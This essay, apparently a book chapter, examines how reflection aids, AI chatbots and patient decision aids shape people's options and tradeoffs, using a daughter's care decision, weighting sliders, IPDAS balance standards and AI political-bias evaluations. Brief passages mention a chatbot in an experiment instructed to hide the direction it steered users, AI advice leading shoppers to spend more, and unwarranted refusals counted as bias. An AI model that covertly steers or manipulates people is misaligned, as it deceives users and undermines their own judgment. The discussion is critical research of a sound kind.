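An AI model can list more options in a few seconds than the daughter is likely to think of in an evening, including the live-in carer she has never heard of. It is harder to say whether people who use such lists end up considering more options or fewer. EMARKETER's *AI expands discovery and gives smaller companies an opening* describes AI tools as widening the range of products that shoppers consider. EMARKETER's *AI is quietly deciding which products consumers never see* cites a February 2026 survey of 1,035 American adults, in which about half of those who shop with AI said they had abandoned a purchase after an assistant raised concerns. Both effects are possible, since a model can add options early in a conversation and remove them later. These are trade reports, and the survey data are self-reported.

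There is better evidence that a model's suggestions resemble each other from one user to the next. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalyzed earlier experiments on creative tasks, including one that asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts. Nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". According to Penn Today, every idea from people working without AI was unique. Penn Today also reports that the original experiments had rated ChatGPT users' ideas as more original and useful when judged individually. *Study: ChatGPT's creativity gap* (Axios, 2025) reports that the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may vary more.

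Originality matters in inventing toys, but it has no value in itself in choosing care for a parent. If a thousand daughters get the same six good options, each may be better off than she would have been with her own two. The danger is that they will also miss the same options. When a popular model tends to leave out assisted living, a large part of the public loses that option, whereas a nurse who forgets it affects only her own patients. Families who compare notes will find that their lists agree, and may take this as a sign that nothing is missing.

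Tailoring the list to each user would reduce the sameness, though it may narrow the options in a different way. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) studied AI agents that made choices on people's behalf. Generic agents made people's choices more alike but gave each person more variety, and personalized agents did the opposite. The paper's discussion leaves open whether the same happens when people talk with a model and decide for themselves. If it does, a chatbot that knows the daughter is devoted to her father may list three ways of keeping him at home.

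ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who relied on conversational AI such as ChatGPT for shopping advice tended to spend more, even when the products were no better. A model could cause this through which products it lists or how it describes them. A reflection aid also chooses which options to include and how to describe them.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as the number of options grew, models chose less accurately and favoured options near the start. This matters when a designer has a model pick, say, the five most suitable of 80 local services before the user sees any. Splitting the list into smaller groups and running it through the model in several orders improved the results considerably, but the tasks each had one correct answer. In the daughter's decision nobody can check the answer, and comparing the winners of each group resembles the flying club's votes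 between sets of options, so the grouping could decide which services make the shortlist.

Researchers also test models for the decoy effect. In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025), the model chooses between two options, then chooses again with an irrelevant third option present. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) similarly tests a commercial decision model called Jev, using a method fixed in advance. Designers can run the same test on any model that shortlists options for their users. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) gives them a reason to, since it reports that models react strongly to how a choice is arranged.

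A model that writes the list could also create a decoy without anyone intending it. If asked for three options, it may write two good ones and add a weaker variant of the first to reach three. A designer can check for this by generating many lists for the same message and counting how often one option is worse than another in every listed respect.

### Four remedies

The most promising remedy is to have users write down their own options before they see any others. In *Timing Matters* (2025), 60 people came up with supporting ideas for a piece of writing, using a language model either from the start or only after thinking alone. Those who thought alone first had ideas less similar to the model's, with an average similarity score of 0.65 against 0.90. (The published test statistic for this difference is too large, but the averages and spreads give the reported effect size of 0.75.) This group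 also produced more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, though that difference could be due to chance. Their ideas were no more varied than the other group's.

Less overlap with the model isn't always better. If the model suggests a live-in carer and the daughter adds one to her list, the overlap rises, but she has gained an option. The strongest reason for her to list her own options first is that she can then see which were hers and which came from the aid. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Meincke also recommends starting with human ideas and using several models, though this is advice rather than a finding.

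How the model responds to her list also matters. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) proposes that the user give her reasoning first and that the AI then extend it, so that she doesn't have to make sense of a separate AI viewpoint. This suits someone who has the right options and needs help comparing them. But if the daughter has listed only Elm House and carrying on, an assistant that builds on her reasoning could develop both thoroughly and never mention a third option. When helping her identify options, the aid should take her list first and then add to it openly.

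A "none of these" option is easy to add, and it prevents an aid from forcing a choice between two options that the user dislikes. Gheondea-Eladi found aids from one publisher, Healthwise, that asked patients what they needed to do before deciding but gave them no way to answer "nothing". None of the experiments above tested whether "none of these" makes people look for other options. The car experiment suggests that it won't do much, because people gave little weight to a catch-all branch even when most of the probability belonged there. "None of these" also groups every unlisted option under one label, as the patient aids did with "do not". A question such as "What would you do if none of these were possible?" may work better, because the user has to name an alternative.

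Randomizing the order of options gives each one an equal chance of coming first, but, as with rotating the questions in a poll, each person still sees only one order. With a model's shortlist, the designer can do better by running the same options through the model in many orders and combining the results before anyone sees them. Random order doesn't add missing options or remove a decoy, which only has to appear in the same list as the option it makes look better. Telling users that Ash Lodge is worse than Elm House in every listed respect might even strengthen the effect, if Simonson is right that a decoy works when people notice that it is worse. The designer would do better to drop Ash Lodge from the main comparison, or to mention it only if Elm House has no room.

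The last remedy is to state what the aid leaves out. This would be new to most patient decision aids, since Gheondea-Eladi found that only two of the 20 acknowledged gaps in what was known. For the first opening, the statement might read: "This aid does not cover live-in care, because few families can afford it." That sentence puts live-in care on the list after all, with a reason the daughter can dispute if, for example, she knows that her brother would pay half. The statement should also give the aid's goal, because what counts as an option depends on it. Assisted living is an obvious option if the goal is the father's independence and a poor one if the goal is round-the-clock safety.

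Designers can disclose only the omissions they know about. If a designer has never heard of assisted living, her statement of what the list omits won't mention it, even if she is honest, and might make the list look more complete than it is. With an AI model, she can count which options appear over many runs, as when auditing its questions, and compare the results with a list drawn up by carers, care workers and social services. If assisted living appears in four lists out of ten, she can make it a fixed entry. The same check applies to a menu of ethical theories, though it's much harder to say who should draw up the full list.

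## Weighting sliders and the tradeoffs people refuse to make

Reflection aids often ask users to set a slider for how much each consideration matters, then rank the options by those settings. Standards for patient decision aids expect designers to help people clarify their values, and some good evidence supports weighting. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 review of randomized trials of 43 values clarification methods, found that explicit exercises reduced choices at odds with people's values by about four percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes weighting, did better on this measure than the others. But a trial can compare choices only with the values it has recorded, and a slider can't record a user's refusal to trade one consideration for another.

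### What the sliders calculate

Most tools of this kind use an additive formula:

score = (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

Each value is a rating, here from 0 to 100, of how well an option does on one consideration, and the weights add up to 100%. Suppose the daughter gives 20% each to cost and to her promise, and 30% each to her own time and her father's safety. In this invented example, a live-in carer costs £200 a day, Elm House costs £140 and carrying on costs nothing. The cost scale runs from 0 for the most expensive option to 100 for the cheapest.

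| Option | Cost (20%) | Her time (30%) | His safety (30%) | Promise (20%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 46 |
| Live-in carer | 0 | 70 | 70 | 100 | 62 |
| Elm House | 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 66 |

Elm House scores 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 66, so the aid ranks it first. The formula assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of any other. Compared with the live-in carer, Elm House loses 20 points for the broken promise but gains 18 for time and safety and 6 for its lower fee. Without the fees, the live-in carer would lead by 62 to 60. The saving of £60 a day is enough to change the ranking in favour of breaking her promise, and she can't see this from the scores.

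The daughter's settings also put a price on the promise. Saving £10 a day adds one point to an option's score and keeping the promise adds 20, so the formula values the promise at £200 a day. She never chose that figure, which comes from giving cost and the promise equal weights on a list where the most expensive option costs £200 a day. If the designer adds a private clinic that costs £800 a day and is otherwise like Elm House, the cost scale stretches and the price of the promise rises to £800 a day. The live-in carer then overtakes Elm House, 77 to 76.5, although the daughter hasn't moved a slider and nobody would choose the clinic. A designer can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, and can also show users the exchange rates their settings imply.

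### Why "never" has no weight

The daughter may say that she wouldn't break her promise for any sum of money. On the original list, the price that the sliders put on the promise is:

price per day = £200 × (weight of the promise ÷ weight of cost)

If she raises the promise's weight to 99% and the other considerations share the last 1% in the same proportions as before, cost gets 0.25% and the price is £79,200 a day. At 99.9% it is £799,200. At any setting below 100% the price is finite, so a large enough sum would outweigh the promise. At 100% no sum is enough, but cost, time and safety count for nothing, so carrying on alone and hiring a carer tie at 100 points, though she would much rather have help.

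Giving the promise a large weight can still produce the ranking she wants from a short list. Once it has more than half the weight, no option that breaks it completely can beat one that keeps it, because the other considerations together can't add enough points. Partial breaches are harder to rule out. If the designer gives a fortnight's respite stay at Elm House 90 points for the promise, gains elsewhere can make up for the missing ten, whether or not she thinks the stay would break her word. Her 60% also looks the same as the 60% of someone who would willingly reconsider the promise for larger gains elsewhere.

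Language models can now carry out the whole exercise. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) describes AI agents that identify the options, the criteria, and a weight for each criterion. In *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), models apply a method that derives the weights by comparing criteria two at a time. Such weights can be fragile. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compared decisions based on a model's average weights with decisions that allowed for uncertainty in those weights. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for outpatient clinics and 5 of 6 for emergency departments. A daughter who asks a chatbot to "weigh it all up" may therefore get a ranking that depends on weights she did not choose.

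Better estimates of people's weights wouldn't solve the problem that people refuse to make some tradeoffs. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which infers people's weights from the comparisons they make, limits its method to the additive model and says vetoes and strict priorities need a different specification.

### The hospital administrator

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic tradeoff sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

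In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In the taboo version, he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 it would cost on things like better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, he had to choose which of two sick boys would get the only liver. Some people read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. The table gives the readers' average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

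| Tradeoff | Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| | Spends the money on other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic | Saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| | Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When two lives were at stake, people thought better of Robert if he had deliberated for a long time. When the choice was between a life and money, they thought worse of him for deliberating, even if he saved the child. When he chose the money, the difference between quick and slow decisions was small enough to be chance. The experimenters changed speed and difficulty together, so the results don't show whether people minded the slowness or the difficulty.

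These were judgments of a stranger in a story, but they matter for a tool meant to make people deliberate. If the daughter spends an evening adjusting sliders for her promise and the fees, and her brother later sees the settings, he may think less of her even if she keeps her word. She may also feel uneasy. In an earlier experiment with student political activists, mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to join a campaign against selling adoption rights after judging a list of taboo exchanges than before (about 5.6 versus 4.4 out of 7). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that merely considering such exchanges may leave people feeling contaminated, though they accept that the list may just have made the threat seem more real.

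Some people will refuse to answer the question. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are offended when asked to put a monetary value on their children or their loyalty to their country. *What's bad is easy* distinguishes people who exercise a right by refusing to answer from people whom a badly worded question has shut out. If an aid records only a slider left in the middle, both groups look the same as someone who gives the promise medium importance.

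The designer can't settle in advance which exchanges are taboo, because people disagree about them. In the experiment with activists, liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged by exchanges such as buying votes and paying someone to serve a prison sentence, while libertarians hardly minded. Socialists also objected to some ordinary purchases more than the others did. The libertarian group had only 12 members, but it differed greatly from the others.

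### How redescription changes the tradeoff

*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo tradeoff once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert's choice would become tragic if the story said that the new equipment would save two other children. For the daughter, the £60-a-day difference between Elm House and a live-in carer comes to £21,900 a year. "Would you break your promise to save £21,900 a year?" describes a taboo tradeoff, while "Would you keep your promise if it used up the money for your son's treatment?" describes a tragic one.

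The second question may be fair. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that money has little value apart from what it buys, so a million dollars that would pay for your mother's life-saving operation is worth your mother's life in that choice. If the money would go to the son's treatment, leaving that out would be more misleading than including it. If it would go on a new kitchen, the tragic wording would be false. The designer usually doesn't know, so the aid should ask the daughter what the money would otherwise pay for.

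Describing a taboo tradeoff as routine takes less effort and is harder to spot. The first opening did this by calling her promise a "wish to keep things as they have been", and a column of identical sliders does it by presenting the promise in the same form as the fee.

### Whether there is a common scale

*Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang, 2001) sets out the philosopher Joseph Raz's 1986 argument that part of having some commitments is refusing to trade them. Most people would refuse money to give up a friend and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks this reaction is part of being a friend. It expresses the belief that friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In his view, someone who thinks otherwise makes no factual error but is incapable of friendship.

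Raz also explains why people accept some exchanges that resemble the ones they refuse. A person may move away from a friend for a better-paid job, because work and friendship compete legitimately within a life, but taking cash to stop seeing the friend is a direct exchange of friendship for money. On this view, sliders can misrepresent the daughter's decision even when every figure is right. Setting her promise against pounds per day makes the exchange look direct, although it is indirect if she moves her father because she has to work.

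Chang rejects the argument. She thinks someone can judge a friendship to be worth more than a dollar and still be a friend. Incomparability is also symmetrical. If friendship can't be compared with money, money can't be compared with friendship, so it's hard to see how incomparability expresses respect for friendship in particular. The belief that any amount of friendship is better than any amount of money would explain the refusal more simply. Raz admits that some rankings fit people's choices but denies that they capture how people value their friends.

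Chang's objections seem stronger than Raz's argument, but they don't justify the sliders. The belief that no amount of money is enough is a ranking that the additive formula can't express with any finite weight.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) uses the small-improvement argument to question the assumption that if two things are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good. Suppose neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy seems better than the other. If they were equally good, raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 would make law the better career. It doesn't seem to, so they were not equally good either.

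One objection is that we may not know which career is better. Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You can judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. You are the authority on what tastes better to you, so it is hard to say what you would be ignorant of. A sceptic could accept this for drinks but deny it for careers. Another objection is that "better" is vague, and Chang later agreed that the small-improvement argument alone doesn't rule this out.

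Chang concludes that such things are still comparable, and she calls their relation "on a par". Mozart may be neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, nor equally creative. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of small reductions in talent leads from Michelangelo to that sculptor. If no small reduction can make two artists incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

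Scores can't represent parity, because one number must be higher than, lower than or equal to another. If Elm House and the live-in carer tied, cutting Elm House's fee by £1 a day would put it ahead by a tenth of a point. Letting users set a range instead of a point would stop such a small difference from deciding the result, though Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges can't represent parity either. The daughter's problem is close to a comparison Chang considers hard, between the duty to keep promises and the requirement to avoid causing unnecessary pain. If she finds her options on a par, a ranking gives her a winner even though her values don't favour either one.

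### What happens when someone tests a refusal

The best argument for sliders is that people trade these values anyway. People who say they would never exchange life for money still risk crossing a road to collect a large cheque. If the daughter keeps caring for her father alone because a live-in carer is expensive, she is giving up some of his safety to save £200 a day. Leaving this tradeoff out of an aid doesn't prevent it, and may mean she makes it without noticing.

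*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) studied protected values, which people say they would not trade for any benefit. In one experiment, some participants had to think of a benefit that might justify harms such as wiping out a species of fish. The share of values they treated as protected fell from 48% to 34% for the items they had thought about and hardly changed for the others. In another experiment, a similar challenge produced no significant overall drop (57% to 54%).

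People were also less absolute about small risks. In a third experiment, participants judged a genetically engineered wheat whose benefit was certain. Even when they had expressed a protected value, they approved the wheat 43% of the time if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and 8% if it was 1 in 10. Baron and Leshner call such values "strong opinions, weakly held" and propose using small risks to measure the tradeoffs people will accept.

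Their results are good evidence that many people say "never" before they have thought of the exceptions, but weaker evidence that people would trade a protected value for something of a different kind. Among the protected values that people reconsidered in the fish experiment, 20 led to an exchange of like for like, such as lives for lives, and only nine to an exchange for something different. People had mostly moved to accepting tragic tradeoffs, although earlier questions about such exchanges may have prompted those answers. The challenge was also one-sided, since it asked only for reasons to give up a refusal. Building the same question into a tool would probably soften some commitments, and the designer can't assume that the softer answer is the user's true one.

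Softening protected values may make people more susceptible to framing. In *Protected Values*, a study of environmental decisions, people with strong protected values were immune to framing effects, while people with few showed robust effects. The study compared different people, so it doesn't show that loosening a commitment makes someone easier to sway. But a slanted aid would probably have less influence on a daughter who is sure of her promise than on one whom the aid has just made unsure.

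### Designs that let a user refuse

A threshold is a minimum, and no gain elsewhere can make up for missing it. If the daughter requires at least 50 for safety and a kept promise, only the live-in carer remains. If she also sets a limit of £150 a day, no option remains. This usefully shows her that the requirements she called fixed conflict with each other, whereas the sliders would have traded them off and still produced a winner. The aid must then prompt her to choose which limit to relax, and she may choose whichever one it lists first.

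With ordered priorities, the aid compares the options on the most important consideration and uses the next one only to break ties. If the promise comes first, the live-in carer wins. If safety comes first, Elm House wins, and it would still win if it scored 71 on safety and the carer scored 70, however much the promise mattered. Ordering suits someone with one overriding commitment but is too rigid for most other concerns. Some ethical theories provide ready-made orderings or weights, and a designer who offers one sets these priorities for the user.

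A "not for trade" mark lets the user say more precisely what she won't exchange for what. The daughter might rule out breaking her promise to save money but not to keep her father safe. The aid would then ignore fees whenever it compared an option that keeps the promise with one that breaks it. On her original settings, the live-in carer would beat Elm House by 62 to 60, and fees would still count when the aid compared the live-in carer with carrying on. This design fits the difference between taboo and tragic tradeoffs better than the others do. Its weakness is that comparing pairs by different rules can produce a circular ranking, as the family's votes did. The aid should then show the conflict and give no ranking.

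Baron and Leshner's results suggest that people may mark more than they would actually refuse to trade. The aid can test a mark by asking what the refusal covers, such as whether a fortnight's respite stay would break the promise, or whether her father would have wanted her to keep it if he became unsafe at home. These questions clarify the commitment without asking what she would accept in exchange for giving it up. To treat users evenly, the aid should also ask those who mark nothing whether there is anything they would refuse to trade.

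With a chatbot, the daughter can state her refusal in a sentence, so the designer doesn't need to add a special control for it. The designer should test whether the model still respects the refusal twenty messages later, when she mentions that Elm House has cut its fees.

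## The balance standard for patient decision aids

When the daughter tells a chatbot that she won't trade her promise for money, she can check whether its later replies respect that. Checking whether it has described her options fairly is much harder, because she would already need to know what a fair description contains. Medicine has a written standard for this problem, which requires the makers of patient decision aids to present options in a balanced way. Researchers have spent two decades working out what balance means and how to measure it.

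### A standard agreed by vote

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration began in 2003 as a group of volunteers. Stacey and Volk (2021) explain in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* that it formed in response to growing evidence that aids change what patients choose. For example, fewer patients had hysterectomies or operations on slipped discs when they knew about nonsurgical treatments. People in the field welcomed such changes if the aid was unbiased, but worried that without standards, makers could use aids to present biased information.

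The collaboration had more than 100 researchers, clinicians, patients and policymakers from 14 countries rate possible criteria from 1 to 9. The highly rated criteria became a 74-item checklist. The group left out patients' stories because the evidence about them conflicted. A second panel of 127 people then voted on which criteria an aid must meet to avoid exposing patients to harmful bias. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* lists six criteria that a tool must meet to count as a patient decision aid, six for certification, four more for aids about screening tests, and 28 for quality.

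In 2016 Washington State began certifying aids against these criteria. Clinicians who use a certified aid gain stronger legal protection. The state usually invites submissions on a named topic, such as joint replacement. Certification therefore requires a finished aid about one decision, which reviewers can examine in full before any patient sees it.

### The four parts of the 2013 definition

The original standards required balance but did not define it. Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, searched 40 articles for a definition and found one, stated or implied, in only 12. They combined these into a single definition, the "complete and unbiased presentation of the relevant options" and of the information about them. The definition covers both content and format and requires a presentation that lets people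 process the information without bias.

An aid is complete if it covers every relevant option and every aspect of each one, including its risks, benefits, uncertainties and procedures. Somebody has to decide which options are relevant, as the designer of the daughter's first opening did by leaving out live-in care. Researchers disagree about whether aids should always include the option of doing nothing. As a compromise, Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that when the evidence doesn't support doing nothing, an aid can describe what would happen without treatment but not present this as a reasonable choice.

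An aid is unbiased if it gives equal weight to positive and negative information and doesn't pass judgment on either. Even when the facts are complete and true, page layout or the choice between "seven in ten have settled" and "three in ten have not" can slant them.

The last part of the definition concerns the reader's thinking. People have limited attention, so they tend to rely on shortcuts when a decision is uncertain. If information is missing, for instance, they ignore the gap and may overvalue or undervalue an option. An editor can check the other parts by reading the aid, but only an experiment with readers can test this one. The experimenter also needs to know what readers would have thought without the bias. If the bias is a mistaken belief about a risk, the experimenter can compare that belief with the true figure. But if people construct their preferences as they read, as Slovic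 thinks they often do, there may be no earlier preference to compare with the new one.

### What users' ratings measure

Ten of the 40 articles reported how balanced an aid seemed to a group of at least ten people. These articles all used ratings from users or patients, usually on a five-point scale. The table groups the results by whether the aid displayed the options side by side for point-by-point comparison.

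| Layout of the aid | Studies | Users who found it completely balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with the probability of each outcome | 4 | 71%, 80%, 95%, 96% |
| Side by side, with arguments mostly in words | 2 | 89%, 94% |
| No side-by-side display | 2 | 48%, 57% |
| Unclear | 2 | 16%, 56% |

The aids with side-by-side displays did much better, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the reviewers counted the two unclear aids as having no display, and they compared different studies with different readers. The 48% came from adults with low education who read about bowel cancer screening. The 95% and 96% came from prostate cancer patients, in two studies that one of the reviewers co-wrote. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would have to split one group at random and give both halves the same aid, with the display included for only one half.

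Ratings also measure only how balanced an aid seems, as Abhyankar and colleagues acknowledge. Users can't mark an aid down for leaving out an option they have never heard of, and Gheondea-Eladi found that 12 of 20 approved aids left branches of the decision undiscussed. If a hospital gives the daughter a table comparing Elm House with carrying on as now, with rows for sleep, safety, fees and distress, she may well rate it completely balanced, although it has no column for a live-in carer and no row for her promise.

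Ratings can also be too low. A reader may think an accurate aid is slanted because the evidence favours one option, or because she hoped to choose the other. The lowest rating, 16%, came from a trial of whether an aid for colon cancer screening should include the option of no testing. It is unclear from that figure alone whether users objected to something in the aid or to something missing from it.

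### The 2021 revision

Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, updated the review and included 64 articles. Of these, 42 measured balance quantitatively, but only 13 defined it and eight examined how bias might arise.

The revised definition adds that the information should be objective, transparent, salient and based on evidence, and that the aid should not favour one option over another. It no longer requires that people process the information without bias. Instead, the aid should help them focus on the important elements. This is more realistic, since no designer can guarantee how people will process information. But it makes emphasis part of balance, and the designer has to decide which elements are important. Martin and colleagues mention the features, benefits, harms and procedures of each option, which suits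 a choice between operations. For the daughter's decision, a designer who emphasized her exhaustion and one who emphasized her promise could both claim to meet the standard.

Martin and colleagues also recommend that researchers run experiments to test whether new features of aids cause cognitive biases, and that they consult subject experts as well as patients. Experts can identify some problems that users' ratings don't reveal. A specialist in dementia care would notice that live-in care was missing, but she has no special authority on whether an aid should ask about a promise. IPDAS had not yet changed its criteria when the update appeared, because it wanted a broader consensus process first.

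### Equal space and unequal evidence

Designers who try to give both sides equal weight can create false balance by presenting them as equally well supported when they are not. Suppose that 30 in 100 people in the father's condition have a serious fall within a year if they stay at home, compared with 10 in 100 at Elm House. A table could list falls at home in one column and falls in residential homes in the other. Both entries would be true and equally long, but readers couldn't tell that the risk at home is three times as high unless the table also gave the two figures.

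Abhyankar and colleagues think tables of probabilities may leave less room for bias than tables of arguments, although reliable figures are often disputed or don't exist. The difference in users' ratings of the two kinds of table could be due to chance (p = 0.13), though a comparison of six studies could easily miss a real difference. These ratings provide no evidence that users would notice false balance in a tidy table.

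Figures can correct false balance about facts, but not about how much a promise matters. If the daughter's aid gives three lines to her sleep and three to her promise, a reader who thinks that a promise to a frightened parent matters far more than sleep will call that false balance. Another reader will object that three lines are too many for a promise she made before anyone knew about the dementia. A designer who gives the two equal space is also judging how much each one matters, and can't prove that judgment right with evidence.

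### The case for steering patients

The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, a co-author of the 2013 review, has argued with other colleagues that steering patients is sometimes more ethical than giving them a balanced aid. Abhyankar and colleagues summarize the reasoning. Patients and clinicians already have beliefs that come from misinformation, past experience or professional habits. If a patient starts with a lopsided view, an aid that leans the other way may leave her with a more balanced one. The aid could, for example, put a neglected option first or tell patients what people with similar goals have chosen.

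Others reply that an aid should help patients weigh the options evenly, and that a balanced aid may reduce bias by itself because it makes people consider information they would otherwise skip. By 2013, nobody had shown whether this is enough. Designers could also correct misconceptions in a separate section without changing the comparison of options. If the evidence shows that one option has large benefits and low risks, a health service may reasonably promote it, but Abhyankar and colleagues suggest calling the material a "health promotion tool" so that people don't mistake it for a decision aid.

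The case for steering is strongest when the bias is a factual mistake, because evidence shows which way the patient is wrong and by how much. Even then, a separate correction would often be enough. The case is much weaker when the supposed bias concerns what the patient cares about. The nurse who wrote the first opening could say that devoted carers neglect their own health and need a push to think about it. The chaplain who wrote the second could say that exhausted people lose sight of what they promised. Both would be correcting a supposed bias, but they would push the daughter in opposite directions.

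The steering chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment also pushed against people's starting views, but it had instructions to hide the direction. With a label such as "health promotion tool", people would at least know that an aid is meant to influence them, and those who disagree with its aim could look for another one.

### How AI developers test for even-handedness

AI developers have their own tests of balance, mostly about politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes similar requests from opposing political sides, such as a Democratic and a Republican view of healthcare. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, counting a pair as even-handed if both answers had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how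 often the tested model refused to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Answers acknowledged opposing views much less often, with 46% for Opus 4.1 and 31% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model treated the two sides more evenly than Opus 4.8, mainly when users asked it to argue for a position. In the company's chatbot, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views in 75.8% of its answers, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8.

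OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) introduced a different test. According to The Decoder, it has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from liberal to conservative. An AI model rates each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased). Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, covering perspectives unequally and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was mostly neutral but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged prompts, and that strongly liberal prompts led to more bias than conservative ones.

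Anthropic's even-handedness score measures whether a model serves two opposed users equally well, whereas an IPDAS reviewer checks whether one patient gets all the relevant information. Suppose the daughter asks a chatbot to help her see why her father should move, and another daughter asks it to help her see why hers should stay at home. Two equally thorough one-sided replies would get a perfect score, even though each woman would read only the reasons for the side she named. That is fine if she wanted an essay for one side, but it makes the score a poor guide to reflection aids. The share of answers that acknowledge opposing views is closer to what IPDAS requires.

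Unlike a patient with a single booklet, a grader who reads both answers can notice when one contains something the other lacks. She is less likely to notice what is missing from both. The developer also chooses the only two sides in each pair, so a pair about Elm House and carrying on as now would not test whether the model ever mentions live-in care.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85% in a similar exercise. This doesn't prove that the models' scores are right, because they may have similar blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two models disagreed about Llama 4, GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

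These tests can also reward false balance. One of Anthropic's measures gives credit for caveats and opposing views, so a model could raise its score by adding them even where the evidence is one-sided. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should represent several perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus, but someone still has to decide which questions those are. Researchers also need a reference point for the political middle. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a comparison of about 148,000 texts by six models with the positions of Sweden's parties. Most models ended up near the middle, while Grok departed from it on migration, crime and gender. Anthropic mainly tested American politics, where the middle may differ. A model that stays in the middle in either country still favours compromise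 over the positions on both sides.

### What AI aids can take from the medical standard

Some parts of the medical standard apply easily to AI. IPDAS covers the scientific evidence behind an aid and its makers' conflicts of interest. A chatbot can also list its sources, and its developer can disclose its interests. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* shows why such disclosure would be useful. Researchers made two models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. OpenAI's model often used Reddit, Axios and the Associated Press, which all reportedly have content partnerships with OpenAI. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when first asked, so most users would not have seen these recommendations.

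The study also found that the two models looked up different issues. OpenAI's model more often checked where candidates stood on abortion and healthcare, while Grok more often searched for crime, energy, immigration and taxes. This is agenda-setting, and a list of sources would reveal it only indirectly. Developers could also show users the search terms.

Side-by-side displays are also easy to copy, but a designer should check the content of the table before relying on users' approval of it.

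Outside review would improve on current practice. Anthropic has published its test so that others can run it, but it chose the prompts and used its own model as the main grader. OpenAI also used its own model as the grader. In Washington State, by contrast, a state agency decides whether to certify a decision aid.

Certification is the hardest part to transfer to a chatbot, which has no fixed text. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 American ChatGPT users asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT openly recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and its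 tone and sources hardly changed, so the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. The results are preliminary and the effect is small, but a reviewer who tested ChatGPT from a new account would have missed it.

An IPDAS reviewer can also check an aid against a known list of options. A worn knee has a limited number of treatments, but people bring all kinds of decisions to a chatbot, and nobody can list the options for all of them in advance. The medical standard also assumes that there is evidence on the important questions. Trials can show how many patients walk without pain a year after an operation, but not whether the daughter's promise still binds her.

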